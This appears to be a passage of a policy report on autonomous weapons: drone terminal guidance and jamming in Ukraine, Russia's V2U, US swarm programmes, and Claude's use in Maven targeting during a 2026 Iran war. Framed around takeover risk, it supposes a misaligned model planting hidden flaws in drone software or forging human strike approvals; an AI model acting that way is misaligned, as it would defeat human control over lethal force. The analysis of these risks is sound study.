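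Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025). She writes that portable Russian jammers protect a radius of about 200–300 m around valuable equipment. Larger stations disrupt much wider areas, including a strip about 60 km deep along the Russian border. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces complained that Ukrainian jammers often interfered with Ukrainian drones. Hills and buildings can also block a drone's signal.

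A drone flying at 25 m/s crosses a 250 m jamming zone in ten seconds. Software can defeat the jammer by steering for those ten seconds, without doing anything else a pilot does.

### How terminal autonomy works

An attack with terminal autonomy usually goes like this:

1. The pilot flies the drone to the target area by radio.
2. The pilot finds a target on the video and marks it, often by flipping a single switch.
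3. An onboard computer finds the marked object in each new video frame and follows its movement.
4. Flight software steers toward it. While the link lasts, the pilot can still adjust the aim.
5. The drone enters the jammed area, loses the link and completes the attack.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian manufacturer. A pilot locked an unarmed drone onto a car that an employee was driving, then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew to the car by itself. The company's software takes over for the last 500 m, which would take 20 seconds at 25 m/s. According to its maker, ZIR, another Ukrainian system, can lock on from 1 km away and operate by itself for up to 3 km. Another system, VGI-9, has a cruise control that holds a drone's height, speed and direction through a jammed zone so that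 the pilot can look for a target on the far side.

In all these cases a person keeps engagement authority by choosing the target. That choice may give the person less control when software finds the target first. *«Знайшов – уразив»* (2026), Мартищенко's article for Radio Svoboda, quotes a comment describing how AI draws a square around a target a kilometre away that the pilot might not even see. A pilot who attacks whatever is in the square has formal authority over the strike, but the software has largely selected the target.

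### Hit rates and what they are worth

Bondar reports that autonomous guidance raises the share of drone missions that hit their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. If every drone has the same chance *p* of hitting, an army needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average.

| Who steers at the end | Missions that hit | Drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| Highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
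| Onboard software | 70–80% | 1.25–1.4 |

The last row works out at about 1.3 drones per hit, which fits Bondar's statement that units often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The paper also describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, but its figures imply between 3.5 and 8 times.

These numbers come from interviews, and some interviewees sell the equipment. Several military organizations and companies agreed on them, but nobody ran a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software. Units with the best equipment may also have the best pilots. Kirichenko (2025) gives a smaller gain, from 30–50% to around 80%, close to the table's figures for a skilled pilot who switches to software.

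Other reports are less favourable. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* states that the drones "can't hit moving trucks yet", whereas manufacturers told Bondar that VGI-9 could strike vehicles moving at 80 km/h. These claims may describe different products. The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) reports that some of the AI targeting systems rushed to the front did not work well. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, wants standard tests that would show buyers which systems work well. A hit may also fail to destroy the target, because current software can guide a drone to a tank but often can't pick out the tank's weakest point.

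An army could want the software even if it doubts the best figures. The Fourth Law's cheapest module costs $150. If a $500 drone hits 15% of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. With the module the drone costs $650, and at a 75% hit rate each hit would cost about $870. The module would pay for itself even if it raised the hit rate only to 20%. It also saves training time, since soldiers can learn to use autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

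In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. By August 2026 more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems were in use at the front, according to Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre. CSIS reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia has put simple terminal guidance into every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a foam and plywood drone that at first cost about $300. Russian forces launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets, which are more sophisticated and cost around $50,000 each.

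The Molniya's software follows a moving patch of the image that stands out from the background. It doesn't identify the object, so it could presumably switch to the wrong vehicle when two cross paths. More advanced systems recognise types of vehicle, but fog, snow, darkness and camouflage can defeat them. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) discusses dummy targets as a countermeasure now that jamming may be losing its effect. Once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian car gets in the way.

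### Keeping the pilot connected

Armies can also protect the link. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable behind it that carries the video and the pilot's commands, leaving no radio signal to jam. The pilot stays in control until impact. According to The Strategist, Russia was the first to use these drones on a large scale. Sass writes in *The age of robotic warfare has arrived* that they can strike up to 30 km from the front line.

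But the cable is heavy, which shortens the flight and means the drone can carry less explosive. Each drone also needs its own pilot for the whole flight, so fibre solves the jamming problem but not a shortage of operators.

Radio links have also become harder to jam. After Russia lost access to Starlink earlier in 2026, it put more effort into mesh networks, in which drones relay signals for one another so that a jammer has to break several links at once. Ukraine's Lyutyi drone, which is reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful strikes on Russian oil refineries, can fly parts of its route by itself, but an operator mostly steers the last stretch. One operator told Bondar that a mission could come with a minute-by-minute plan of 15 to 20 pages. Ukrainian officials won't discuss how they stay in contact with the drones at long range.

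Jamming therefore doesn't force an army to let software steer. A team of planners and a protected link are worth the expense for a mission against a refinery 1,000 km away, but a cheap onboard chip is often the better buy for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars and attacks one truck. An army can also combine the two methods, and new versions of the Molniya have both a mesh link and onboard target recognition.

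### Drones that may choose their own targets

Russia's V2U could be a larger step, because it may choose its target without a pilot. It is a small one-way attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kg and an estimated range of 40–60 km. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said its key feature was the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The drone navigates by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the ground.

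Operators could take manual control of early V2Us through a Ukrainian mobile-phone network, according to United24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia's AI-powered V2U strike drone*. Drones that Ukrainian forces recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems for this purpose. CSIS reports that those recovered that October and November had no modem or any other external link. They had a powerful Nvidia processor and reportedly ran YOLOv5, a widely available program for detecting objects in images.

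The missing modem is strong evidence that nobody steered the later drones in flight. It is weaker evidence that they picked their own targets, because a drone without a link could also fly to coordinates that an officer chose before launch. The detection software makes it more likely that the drones picked their own targets, though its presence doesn't show how the Russians had set it up.

CSIS also reports that in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. If software alone did this, it picked both a new target and a new plan. But the modems had not yet disappeared, so a human operator may have redirected the drones. Much of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, who know the wreckage best but have an interest in drawing attention to the Western parts in it.

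In July 2026, Bondar and Mande wrote both that nobody had fielded end-to-end autonomy and that Russia was fielding fully autonomous systems. The V2U helps to explain how both statements can be true if they refer to different standards. By end-to-end autonomy they mean that a drone receives a goal and works out everything else, including the route, the target and the method of attack. Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon need only be able to select and engage targets without an operator once activated. The V2U may meet the directive's standard but not the stricter one. CSIS's study of Russia fits this reading, because it credits Russia with "functional independence at the tactical edge" rather than comprehensive autonomy. The study's summary states that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. Its introduction and the July paper omit "likely", but neither gives evidence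 that would remove the doubts about the V2U, so the cautious wording is better.

Ukraine may have tried something similar earlier. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reports a Ukrainian test, two years earlier, of drones set to destroy anything in a given area. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their links, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. The claim comes from one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it.

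Ukraine officially bans drones from choosing human targets on their own in the final stage of an attack. Officials have been discussing with companies whether to relax the ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. If the test happened as Kokhanovskyy described it, Ukrainian forces had already given software full engagement authority, but only in one area and for one flight.

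### Delta, Svod and the people who approve strikes

A drone's onboard software handles the last part of an attack. Much of the earlier work goes through Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system. Delta combines data from drones, satellites, microphones that listen for aircraft, and civilians who report enemy movements through a chatbot. It shows units where friendly and enemy forces are, carries live video and messages, and keeps drones from getting in one another's way. Without such software, Ukraine could hardly coordinate its some 400 types of drone. US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators that Delta connects "every single drone, every sensor, and every shooting platform" in one network.

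Vezha, a part of Delta, uses AI to search drone video. Tsvok told The Strategist that it detects about 70% of enemy hardware, taking about 2.2 seconds per target. He did not give a false-alarm rate, which is needed to judge how far a commander should trust it.

Russia is building Svod, its equivalent of Delta, and many of its drone units already use a volunteer-made system called Glaz/Groza. Less is publicly known about Svod. CSIS describes a typical strike on both sides as one in which a commander decides to engage. Units thus use Delta and Svod to find targets and divide up the work, while people still approve the strikes. Commanders could have less actual authority than this suggests if most targets arrive already marked and they have little time to check them.

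Delta matters more to takeover risk than any single drone, because it keeps running after each attack and connects a large part of the force. If Ukraine allowed it to choose targets and send drones to attack them, it would closely resemble the model in charge of the strait. Neither Delta nor Svod appears to have that authority now.

### Swarms and the second half of 2026

In a true swarm, drones share information, divide up tasks and adjust to losses without waiting for a person. The word is also often used for a large group of drones that each have a separate pilot. In March 2025 Bondar found that Ukraine had tried true swarms only in small experiments. Kronshtadt, a Russian manufacturer, had advertised swarm control since 2021, but CSIS found no evidence that anyone had used it in combat.

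Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that V2U drones operate in groups of two to about six, and CSIS describes formations of six or seven that scatter when one is shot down and then regroup. Markings on the wings may let the drones recognise one another by camera, which would allow them to coordinate without radio. CSIS infers this from photographs and observed behaviour and does not present it as confirmed.

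Terminal autonomy spread further in the second half of 2026. In August, The Strategist reported that Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance were hitting Russian supply lines more than 100 km behind the front. It also cited Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone specialist, who said Russia was making extensive use of Molniya and Geran drones that recognise targets with onboard AI. Two anonymous sources told *The Atlantic* that Ukraine had planned to send 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut down Moscow's airports (described in Thomas, 2026, *Ukraine planned 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut Moscow airports*). Preparations reportedly stopped in July, and a presidential official denied that the project had ever existed.

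AI can't yet fully replace the operator, according to УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from September. McAuliffe wrote that same month in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) that a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones had not arrived but was plausible within a few years. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, seeking international action, has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027. It is hard to judge whether such warnings have come true unless they specify which decisions.

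### Whether jamming concentrates authority in one model

Jamming moves decisions out of headquarters and into the drone. So far this has spread authority across many small machines, each of which has a cheap computer and one task, and explodes at the end of its flight. Azhnyuk told NPR that his drones' software is very different from data-centre models such as Claude, and compared it to a calculator. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but a program that only follows a car across a video image has no evident way to form a plan against its owners.

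Jamming would cut off a powerful model at headquarters from its drones, just as it cuts off human pilots. To keep fighting, the army would have to let each drone act without the model. This supports the sceptics' case, most strongly at the front, where jamming is heaviest. In a capital city far from enemy jammers, a central model could keep its links to the forces around it.

A drone that can't be jammed because it has no receiver also can't receive an order from its own side to stop. This hardly matters for takeover if the drone crashes within the hour, but it would matter more for machines that last longer. Both sides already use "sleeping drones", which wait on the ground for hours until a target appears, and Ukrainian planners want naval drones that wait at sea and attack autonomously after someone activates them remotely. Some of these weapons could remain authorized to attack for days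 or weeks, and nobody could withdraw that authority without a working link.

Separate drones may also share software. The Fourth Law supplies its module to dozens of manufacturers, so one faulty update could affect many kinds of drone at once. Larger AI models may help write such software. *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) cites an Anthropic report that Russian operators are handing entire espionage and weapons workflows to AI agents. A misaligned model that helped write this software could in principle put the same hidden flaw into thousands of drones without commanding them, though nothing suggests that this has happened.

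The number of drones is the stronger pressure toward a single controlling program. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands a month, far more than commanders can follow one by one. In June 2026 the country's defence AI chief predicted that separate AI systems would merge into unified networks that speed up battlefield decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026). An army could build such a network because it had more drones than people to direct them, even if nobody jammed the drones.

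## Operator numbers and one-to-many control in US drone programmes

A single drone can need several people to operate it. According to CSIS, a typical strike by one small attack drone in Ukraine involves a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. At three to six people per drone, an army would need 3,000 to 6,000 people on duty to fly 1,000 drones at once.

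The United States now plans to buy small drones in very large numbers, and it has struggled for years to find crews for the large ones it already owns. In 2008 the US Air Force set a goal of about ten pilots for each round-the-clock drone patrol. By 2015 it was training about 180 drone pilots a year and losing about 240, so it cut the number of patrols from 65 to 60. It also paid bonuses to pilots who stayed, let enlisted airmen fly the unarmed Global Hawk, and later automated the Reaper's take-offs and landings. It did not let software fire the Reaper's missiles, but the software of the time would have done that badly, so this is weak evidence of what the Air Force would do with better AI.

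### How many drones one person can run

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it going again. Then

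fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time,

which is the same as neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one. If a drone can manage alone for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, one person can run 10 ÷ 1 + 1 = 11 drones. A drone that someone steers the whole way has a neglect time of almost zero, so its fan-out is about one.

The formula can also be solved for how long each drone must operate unattended if one person is to control a fleet of a given size.

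| Drones per operator | Neglect time needed if each interaction takes 1 minute | If each takes 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 50 | 49 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 300 | 5 hours | 50 minutes |
| 1,000 | Nearly 17 hours | About 2 hours 45 minutes |

A drone that flies alone for ten minutes has to avoid hills and other aircraft, but one that flies alone for five hours also has to decide where to search, when to recharge and what to do when the weather worsens or another drone goes missing. Larger fleets need longer neglect times, so software makes more of the decisions.

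An operator can avoid some of this by commanding groups. If one person gives orders to ten groups of 30 drones, each group has to operate without new orders for only 9 minutes at a time. But orchestration software still has to assign tasks to the individual drones in each group.

Real operators usually do worse than the formula suggests. The formula assumes that drones need help one at a time. If an enemy attack leaves all 11 needing help at once, the last one waits 10 minutes. Olsen and Goodrich add that each interaction takes longer when the operator has more robots to keep in mind, and that operators who distrust a robot step in sooner than they need to. Neglect time can also mislead, because a slower robot can go longer without attention while getting less done. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that predicts fan-out more accurately than those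 based on neglect time. In earlier research, the ratio ranged from two or three people for one robot to one person for 12 to 16 robots, still far fewer than the hundreds of drones in the imaginary strait.

### Flying, coordination and the decision to fire

Operators spend most of their time flying and coordinating drones, which includes steering them, keeping them apart and choosing which one should look at a suspicious boat. Deciding whether to attack the boat is a separate job, and the work grows with the number of targets, not the number of drones. If 1,000 drones patrolling a sea find 20 possible targets an hour, an officer who spends 30 seconds on each can review them all in 10 minutes. A navy could therefore let software do all the flying and still have a person approve every shot.

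A mass attack is harder. If 300 drones find 300 targets within ten minutes, approving them at 30 seconds each takes 150 minutes of work, so keeping up requires 15 officers. A force that can afford 300 drones can probably find that many. But 30 seconds may not be enough to notice that a truck is an ambulance. At five minutes per target, the force would need 150 officers, and commanders would be tempted to approve targets in batches.

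A shortage of operators is therefore a strong reason to delegate flying and coordination, but usually a weaker reason to delegate the decision to fire. Short warning times and jamming are stronger reasons to delegate that decision.

Delegated coordination still matters for takeover even if the model has no permission to fire. A misaligned model could mass drones near a headquarters or send them away from a place that needed defending. The protection a human veto gives depends on how the approval reaches the weapon. If the orchestration software carries the officer's approval to the drone, it might be able to forge an approval. A separate radio channel and a lock on the weapon that the model can't open would make forgery much harder.

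### Replicator

In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months to offset China's advantage in numbers. In *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) described the plan's funding as uncertain and its details as vague. Officials insisted that humans would always be in control, but experts expected faster computers and direct links between machines to push people into supervisory roles, especially if the military used swarms.

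The first weapon the Pentagon named for the programme was the Switchblade 600, a tube-launched munition that an operator directs by video. Buying thousands of these would have increased the demand for operators. Press reports put the number of drones delivered by the August 2025 deadline in the hundreds. Some models were unreliable, and others cost too much or took too long to build. The Pentagon had also struggled to find software that could make drones from different companies work together.

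Replicator missed its deadline, as several earlier robot programmes had, but it required less invention, because companies were already selling small attack drones when it began. It still lacked one-to-many control, among other parts, and AI has improved a great deal since 2023. The missed deadline is therefore weaker evidence about the next attempt than it seems, although better software would not have fixed the slow production lines.

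CSIS finds that US military drones still lack common control software. Manufacturers sell their own programs, such as Anduril's Lattice, and each mainly works with its maker's drones. This makes it harder for commanders to use an Army drone to find a target for a Navy one. It also means that no single AI model can direct all the drones.

### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

In late 2025 the Pentagon replaced Replicator with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which MeriTalk describes as a "pathfinder" for bringing AI, drones and orchestration technology to troops. DAWG received $225.9 million for 2026, and the Pentagon then asked for about $54 billion for 2027, some 240 times as much. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brought together spending on "all unmanned efforts", including purchases, maintenance and training, so not all of it is for autonomy.

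Nearly all the new money depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, according to Inside Government Contracts (2026). By August, the defence committees' bills had left out all $350 billion the administration wanted to raise this way. DAWG's $54.6 billion was the largest single loss listed in *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (McDougal, 2026). Republicans were working on a smaller reconciliation bill with $60 billion for the Pentagon, but that money was mainly to replace munitions used against Iran. On November 23, Beinart reported in *Coons* (2026) that Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, thought Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation.

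The ordinary spending bills would provide much less. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $1 billion for DAWG, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* adds $3 billion. Congress had not settled on a final figure by late November. Even $1 billion would be more than four times DAWG's 2026 budget.

The senators objected to the method of funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that core military needs require steady annual money, and lists drones among the areas where one-time cash won't be enough. It also notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of the 2025 reconciliation bill's defence money almost a year after Congress passed it.

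A smaller budget will probably mean fewer drones, which would ease the shortage of operators and so reduce one pressure to delegate to AI. But it may do little to slow the development of orchestration software. A $100 million prize for that software is less than 0.2% of the $54 billion request, and DAWG could have paid for it out of its 2026 budget.

### Spoken orders for a swarm

The Pentagon offered a prize of that size in January 2026. DAWG and the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, wanted software that would let a commander direct many drones by stating the desired effect, limits, timing and priorities in ordinary language, instead of clicking through menus for each drone. The contest was to last about six months and move from software alone to tests with real drones.

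In such a system, speech recognition turns the order into text, and a language model turns the text into a list of tasks with places, times and restrictions. Planning software then divides the tasks among the drones, and each drone's onboard computer flies it.

Spoken orders help by shortening each interaction between operator and drone. If a drone can operate alone for 10 minutes, cutting each interaction from 60 seconds to 20 raises the fan-out (the number of drones one operator can control) from 11 to 31 without making the drones any more independent. This is the best argument that spoken orders need not involve more delegation.

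The argument works for an order such as "search the north bank", which leaves little to interpret. But if an officer says, "Watch the river and stop anything that crosses," the model has to decide whether "stop" means shoot and whether "anything" includes a fishing boat. If the drones can act on its interpretation without human confirmation, the model has made part of the decision to engage, even though a human gave the order. The software could read the task back for the officer to confirm. If that took another 20 seconds, the fan-out would fall from 31 to 16, which would give a commander in a hurry a reason to skip the check.

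Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that SpaceX and its AI division, xAI, were competing in the contest. It also reported that OpenAI was supporting an entry but limiting its role to turning commanders' words into digital instructions, and would not control the swarm, integrate weapons or authorize targets. That is a sensible boundary if another program checks the instructions before any drone acts on them. The contest's later phases were to include sharing information about targets and, eventually, whole missions "from launch to termination". Over a whole mission, it would be harder to separate translating an order from carrying it out.

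The contest fits the Pentagon's wider AI strategy, which lists AI-powered swarms and "battle management agents" among its main projects. It isn't clear from the name how much these agents would be allowed to decide.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force is trying one-to-many control on a smaller scale and with larger aircraft. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that carry extra missiles or sensors alongside crewed fighters. Planners have discussed buying at least 1,000, based on two for each of 500 fighters. General Atomics' prototype, the YFQ-42A, first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's, the YFQ-44A, first flew in October.

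Each aircraft has two layers of software. Flight software keeps it stable and on course, while mission software plans how to carry out a task, such as searching an area or guarding the fighter's left side. Collins Aerospace supplied the mission software for the YFQ-42A and Shield AI for the YFQ-44A. Both use a government-owned interface, so the Air Force can change the mission software without redesigning the aircraft. This would also make it easy to install one program on all the jets later.

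The pilot acts as flight leader and assigns tasks to the drones. The pilot is also flying a fighter, so each drone gets only a little attention. If a pilot can spend a tenth of the time on each drone, and each instruction takes 30 seconds, a drone must operate on its own for four and a half minutes between instructions. At 800 km/h, it covers 60 km in that time.

Tests have mostly shown that the software can follow instructions. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20, an older drone that stood in for the new aircraft. For more than four hours in February 2026, the YFQ-42A carried out commands that a ground operator sent to its mission software. The YFQ-44A also began flying with an inert air-to-air missile. None of these flights tested whether software could choose a target well.

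The Air Force says that a human will authorize any use of weapons. An Australian test in December 2025 shows how this can work. A Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a similar uncrewed jet, shot down a target drone with a missile. Software did much of the flying and coordination, a crewed fighter supplied data on the target, and people aboard an E-7A radar aircraft authorized the shot.

But the test didn't involve an enemy trying to cut the link between the aircraft. If jamming cuts off a combat drone, it can hold its fire, perhaps while an enemy fighter shoots at it, or act on permission the pilot gave earlier. For example, a pilot might authorize it to attack any aircraft in a certain block of sky for the next ten minutes. This authority would be episodic and short, but the software would choose the targets during that time.

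Frank Kendall, who ran the programme as Air Force secretary until January 2025, seemed to feel this tension. In November 2023 he told the *New York Times* that letting machines make individual decisions could be the difference between winning and losing. Six months later, after flying in an F-16 controlled by AI, he told the Associated Press that people would always oversee the use of weapons. The statements are compatible if oversight means watching and sometimes vetoing a shot, but not if it means approving each one.

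### What Autonomous Warfare Command would change

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters for these programmes. Its "service-like authorities" are meant to help the whole military adopt drones and robots faster, according to Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The command is due to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027. A temporary team named Project Agincourt is preparing it, and each service will set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker's *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The new command is separate from the smaller, similarly named one that U.S. Southern Command, which covers Latin America, set up in April.

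"Authorities" here means the legal powers of officials, such as the power to buy equipment. Vincent quotes an approved mission statement about building and sustaining "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Neither the statement nor the announcement authorises software to select or engage targets. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons would still apply to whatever the command buys.

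The plan could also shrink. A new combatant command needs approval from Congress, and the start-up money was to come from the doubtful reconciliation bill, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the Project Agincourt memo. The Senate's draft defence policy act would allow but not require a robotics command. Congressional officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the idea drew on Replicator's difficulties and on the drone forces created by Ukraine and Russia.

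Some critics oppose a central command for drones on practical grounds. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute, quoted by Common Dreams, expects many drones to become part of a soldier's personal equipment and wants the services to integrate them at the lowest levels. Integrating them this way would also keep the drones under many different commanders.

The command could affect takeover risk through what it buys. CSIS wants DAWG, or a command built around it, to provide a single orchestration layer that works with any drone from any service. CSIS also wants the military to own this layer and to test how the AI fails before giving it more autonomy. The testing would help, but if every service adopted the layer, one piece of software could reach most of the country's drones before anyone had changed the rules on who may fire.

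## Language models in US targeting during the 2026 Iran war

All the US military's major commands already share one program, the Maven Smart System. It gathers the information that commanders use to choose targets, but it doesn't fly drones. By early 2026 it included Anthropic's frontier model, Claude. On February 28 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, is the best evidence so far of what a frontier model does in a large war and how closely people supervise it.

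### From drone video to a map of the war

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, testified in *Written Statement for the Record* that analysts then often spent sixteen-hour days watching these feeds. The project's head, Colonel Drew Cukor, also wanted a digital map on which an officer could click a white dot, take its coordinates and aim a weapon there. *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) recounts that Cukor expected Google to build the map, but Google didn't renew its contract, so he took the idea to Palantir, a data-analysis company. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, says 179 data feeds now flow into Maven, including satellite images and intercepted signals.

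The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters, first tried Maven in August 2020, without much success. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that by 2022 the corps was using Maven and 20 people to do the targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. The figure comes from a single corps, and CSET took part in the analysis behind it.

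In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary moved to give Maven stable funding as a "program of record", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). By May Maven had more than 50,000 users, and Stanley testified that it served everyone from troops in the field to the president. A general checking a junior officer's work may therefore be relying on the same system the officer used.

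### What Claude did and what people did

Maven's older software picks out objects in pictures, while Claude works mainly with text. A source told CBS News (*How the military is using AI in war*) that Claude mainly sifted through intelligence reports, summarised them and brought up relevant information. The source said people still ran the targeting process.

Other accounts give Claude a larger role. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers.

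These may be two descriptions of the same output. "Target" has a legal definition in the US military, and officers sometimes use another word to avoid it. According to Manson, early in the war in Ukraine American officers shared locations with the Ukrainians as "points of information", a label that fell just short of the definition. If a model picks a point and writes the summary an officer reads, it has done much of the selecting, whatever the point is called.

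But Claude probably did not find most of the first day's targets. American and Israeli planners had spent thousands of hours building target lists, and the United States had kept plans for a war with Iran for decades, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The same report describes how Maven suggested targets before the war, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Senior officials gave a similar description, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, and added that Maven helped choose the weapons. For the opening strikes, the software probably helped mainly by ranking long lists of targets for people to review. The published accounts don't separate Claude's share of the ranking from that of Maven's other software.

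Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said on March 11 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Usually, staff nominate a target, military lawyers review it, and a commander, generally a three-star general or admiral, approves it. Reviewers also check the targets in the last day or two before a strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

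The US military did reduce human involvement in at least one other job during the war. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations command, told senators that on the first day his staff saw Iranian defences endangering their Reaper drones and other aircraft. A small team used AI to pass them top-secret intelligence, with humans "on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time", according to C4ISRNET's *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*. The software could not fire weapons, but the change shows how quickly a unit under threat may move people from doing a task to watching it.

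### Time to review five thousand targets

Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 with them, according to Manson's figures in GZERO Media (2026). Processing a target means preparing it for people to consider. US forces struck far fewer, hitting about 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of 342 a day. The pace was faster at first, with about 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours. According to Task & Purpose, Stanley stated in a sworn declaration that AI helped the military send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

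Reviewing 5,000 targets a day for ten minutes each would take 833 person-hours, or about 104 eight-hour shifts. The table compares this with smaller numbers of targets. Its last column assumes 20 people, the size of the corps's targeting team, each working eight hours.

| Targets a day | Review at ten minutes each | Eight-hour shifts | Time per target for a team of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000: Maven's capacity with language models | 833 hours | 104 | Under 2 minutes |
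| 1,000: its earlier capacity, and about the number struck on the first day | 167 hours | 21 | Nearly 10 minutes |
| 342: average number struck | 57 hours | 7 | 28 minutes |

Central Command could presumably find 104 reviewers, but much of Maven's appeal is that it needs so few people. Twenty people can't carefully examine 5,000 targets, though they could give reasonable attention to the ones US forces struck. Reviewing only those would catch some wrong entries near the top of the list but would miss a missile launcher that the software had wrongly ranked 4,000th.

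Extra analysts also wouldn't give the approving commander more time. A single officer who spent eight hours a day approving every strike would have 84 seconds per strike on an average day and 29 seconds on the first day. These figures are a worst case, because commanders had probably approved many of the opening targets before the war and because they can share the work with deputies.

Some reviewers may not use even the time they have. Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who distrusted the software at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why it had flagged each target. One soldier's experience is weak evidence about thousands of others. The Pentagon would have to provide better evidence, but Defense One (2026) found little sign that it was monitoring how AI affects users' judgement.

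Israel's Lavender program is an earlier case of very short reviews. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders could not check either account. According to Just Security, the reporting indicated that operators often treated Lavender's recommendations as if they were human decisions. At 20 seconds each, four people could review Maven's 5,000 targets in about seven hours.

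### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, a US Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Iranian state media later reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died.

The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. By 2016 a fence separated the two, and later satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. But according to the preliminary findings of a military investigation, which The New York Times described in March, Defense Intelligence Agency data still labelled the building a military target, and Central Command officers used that data to set the missile's coordinates.

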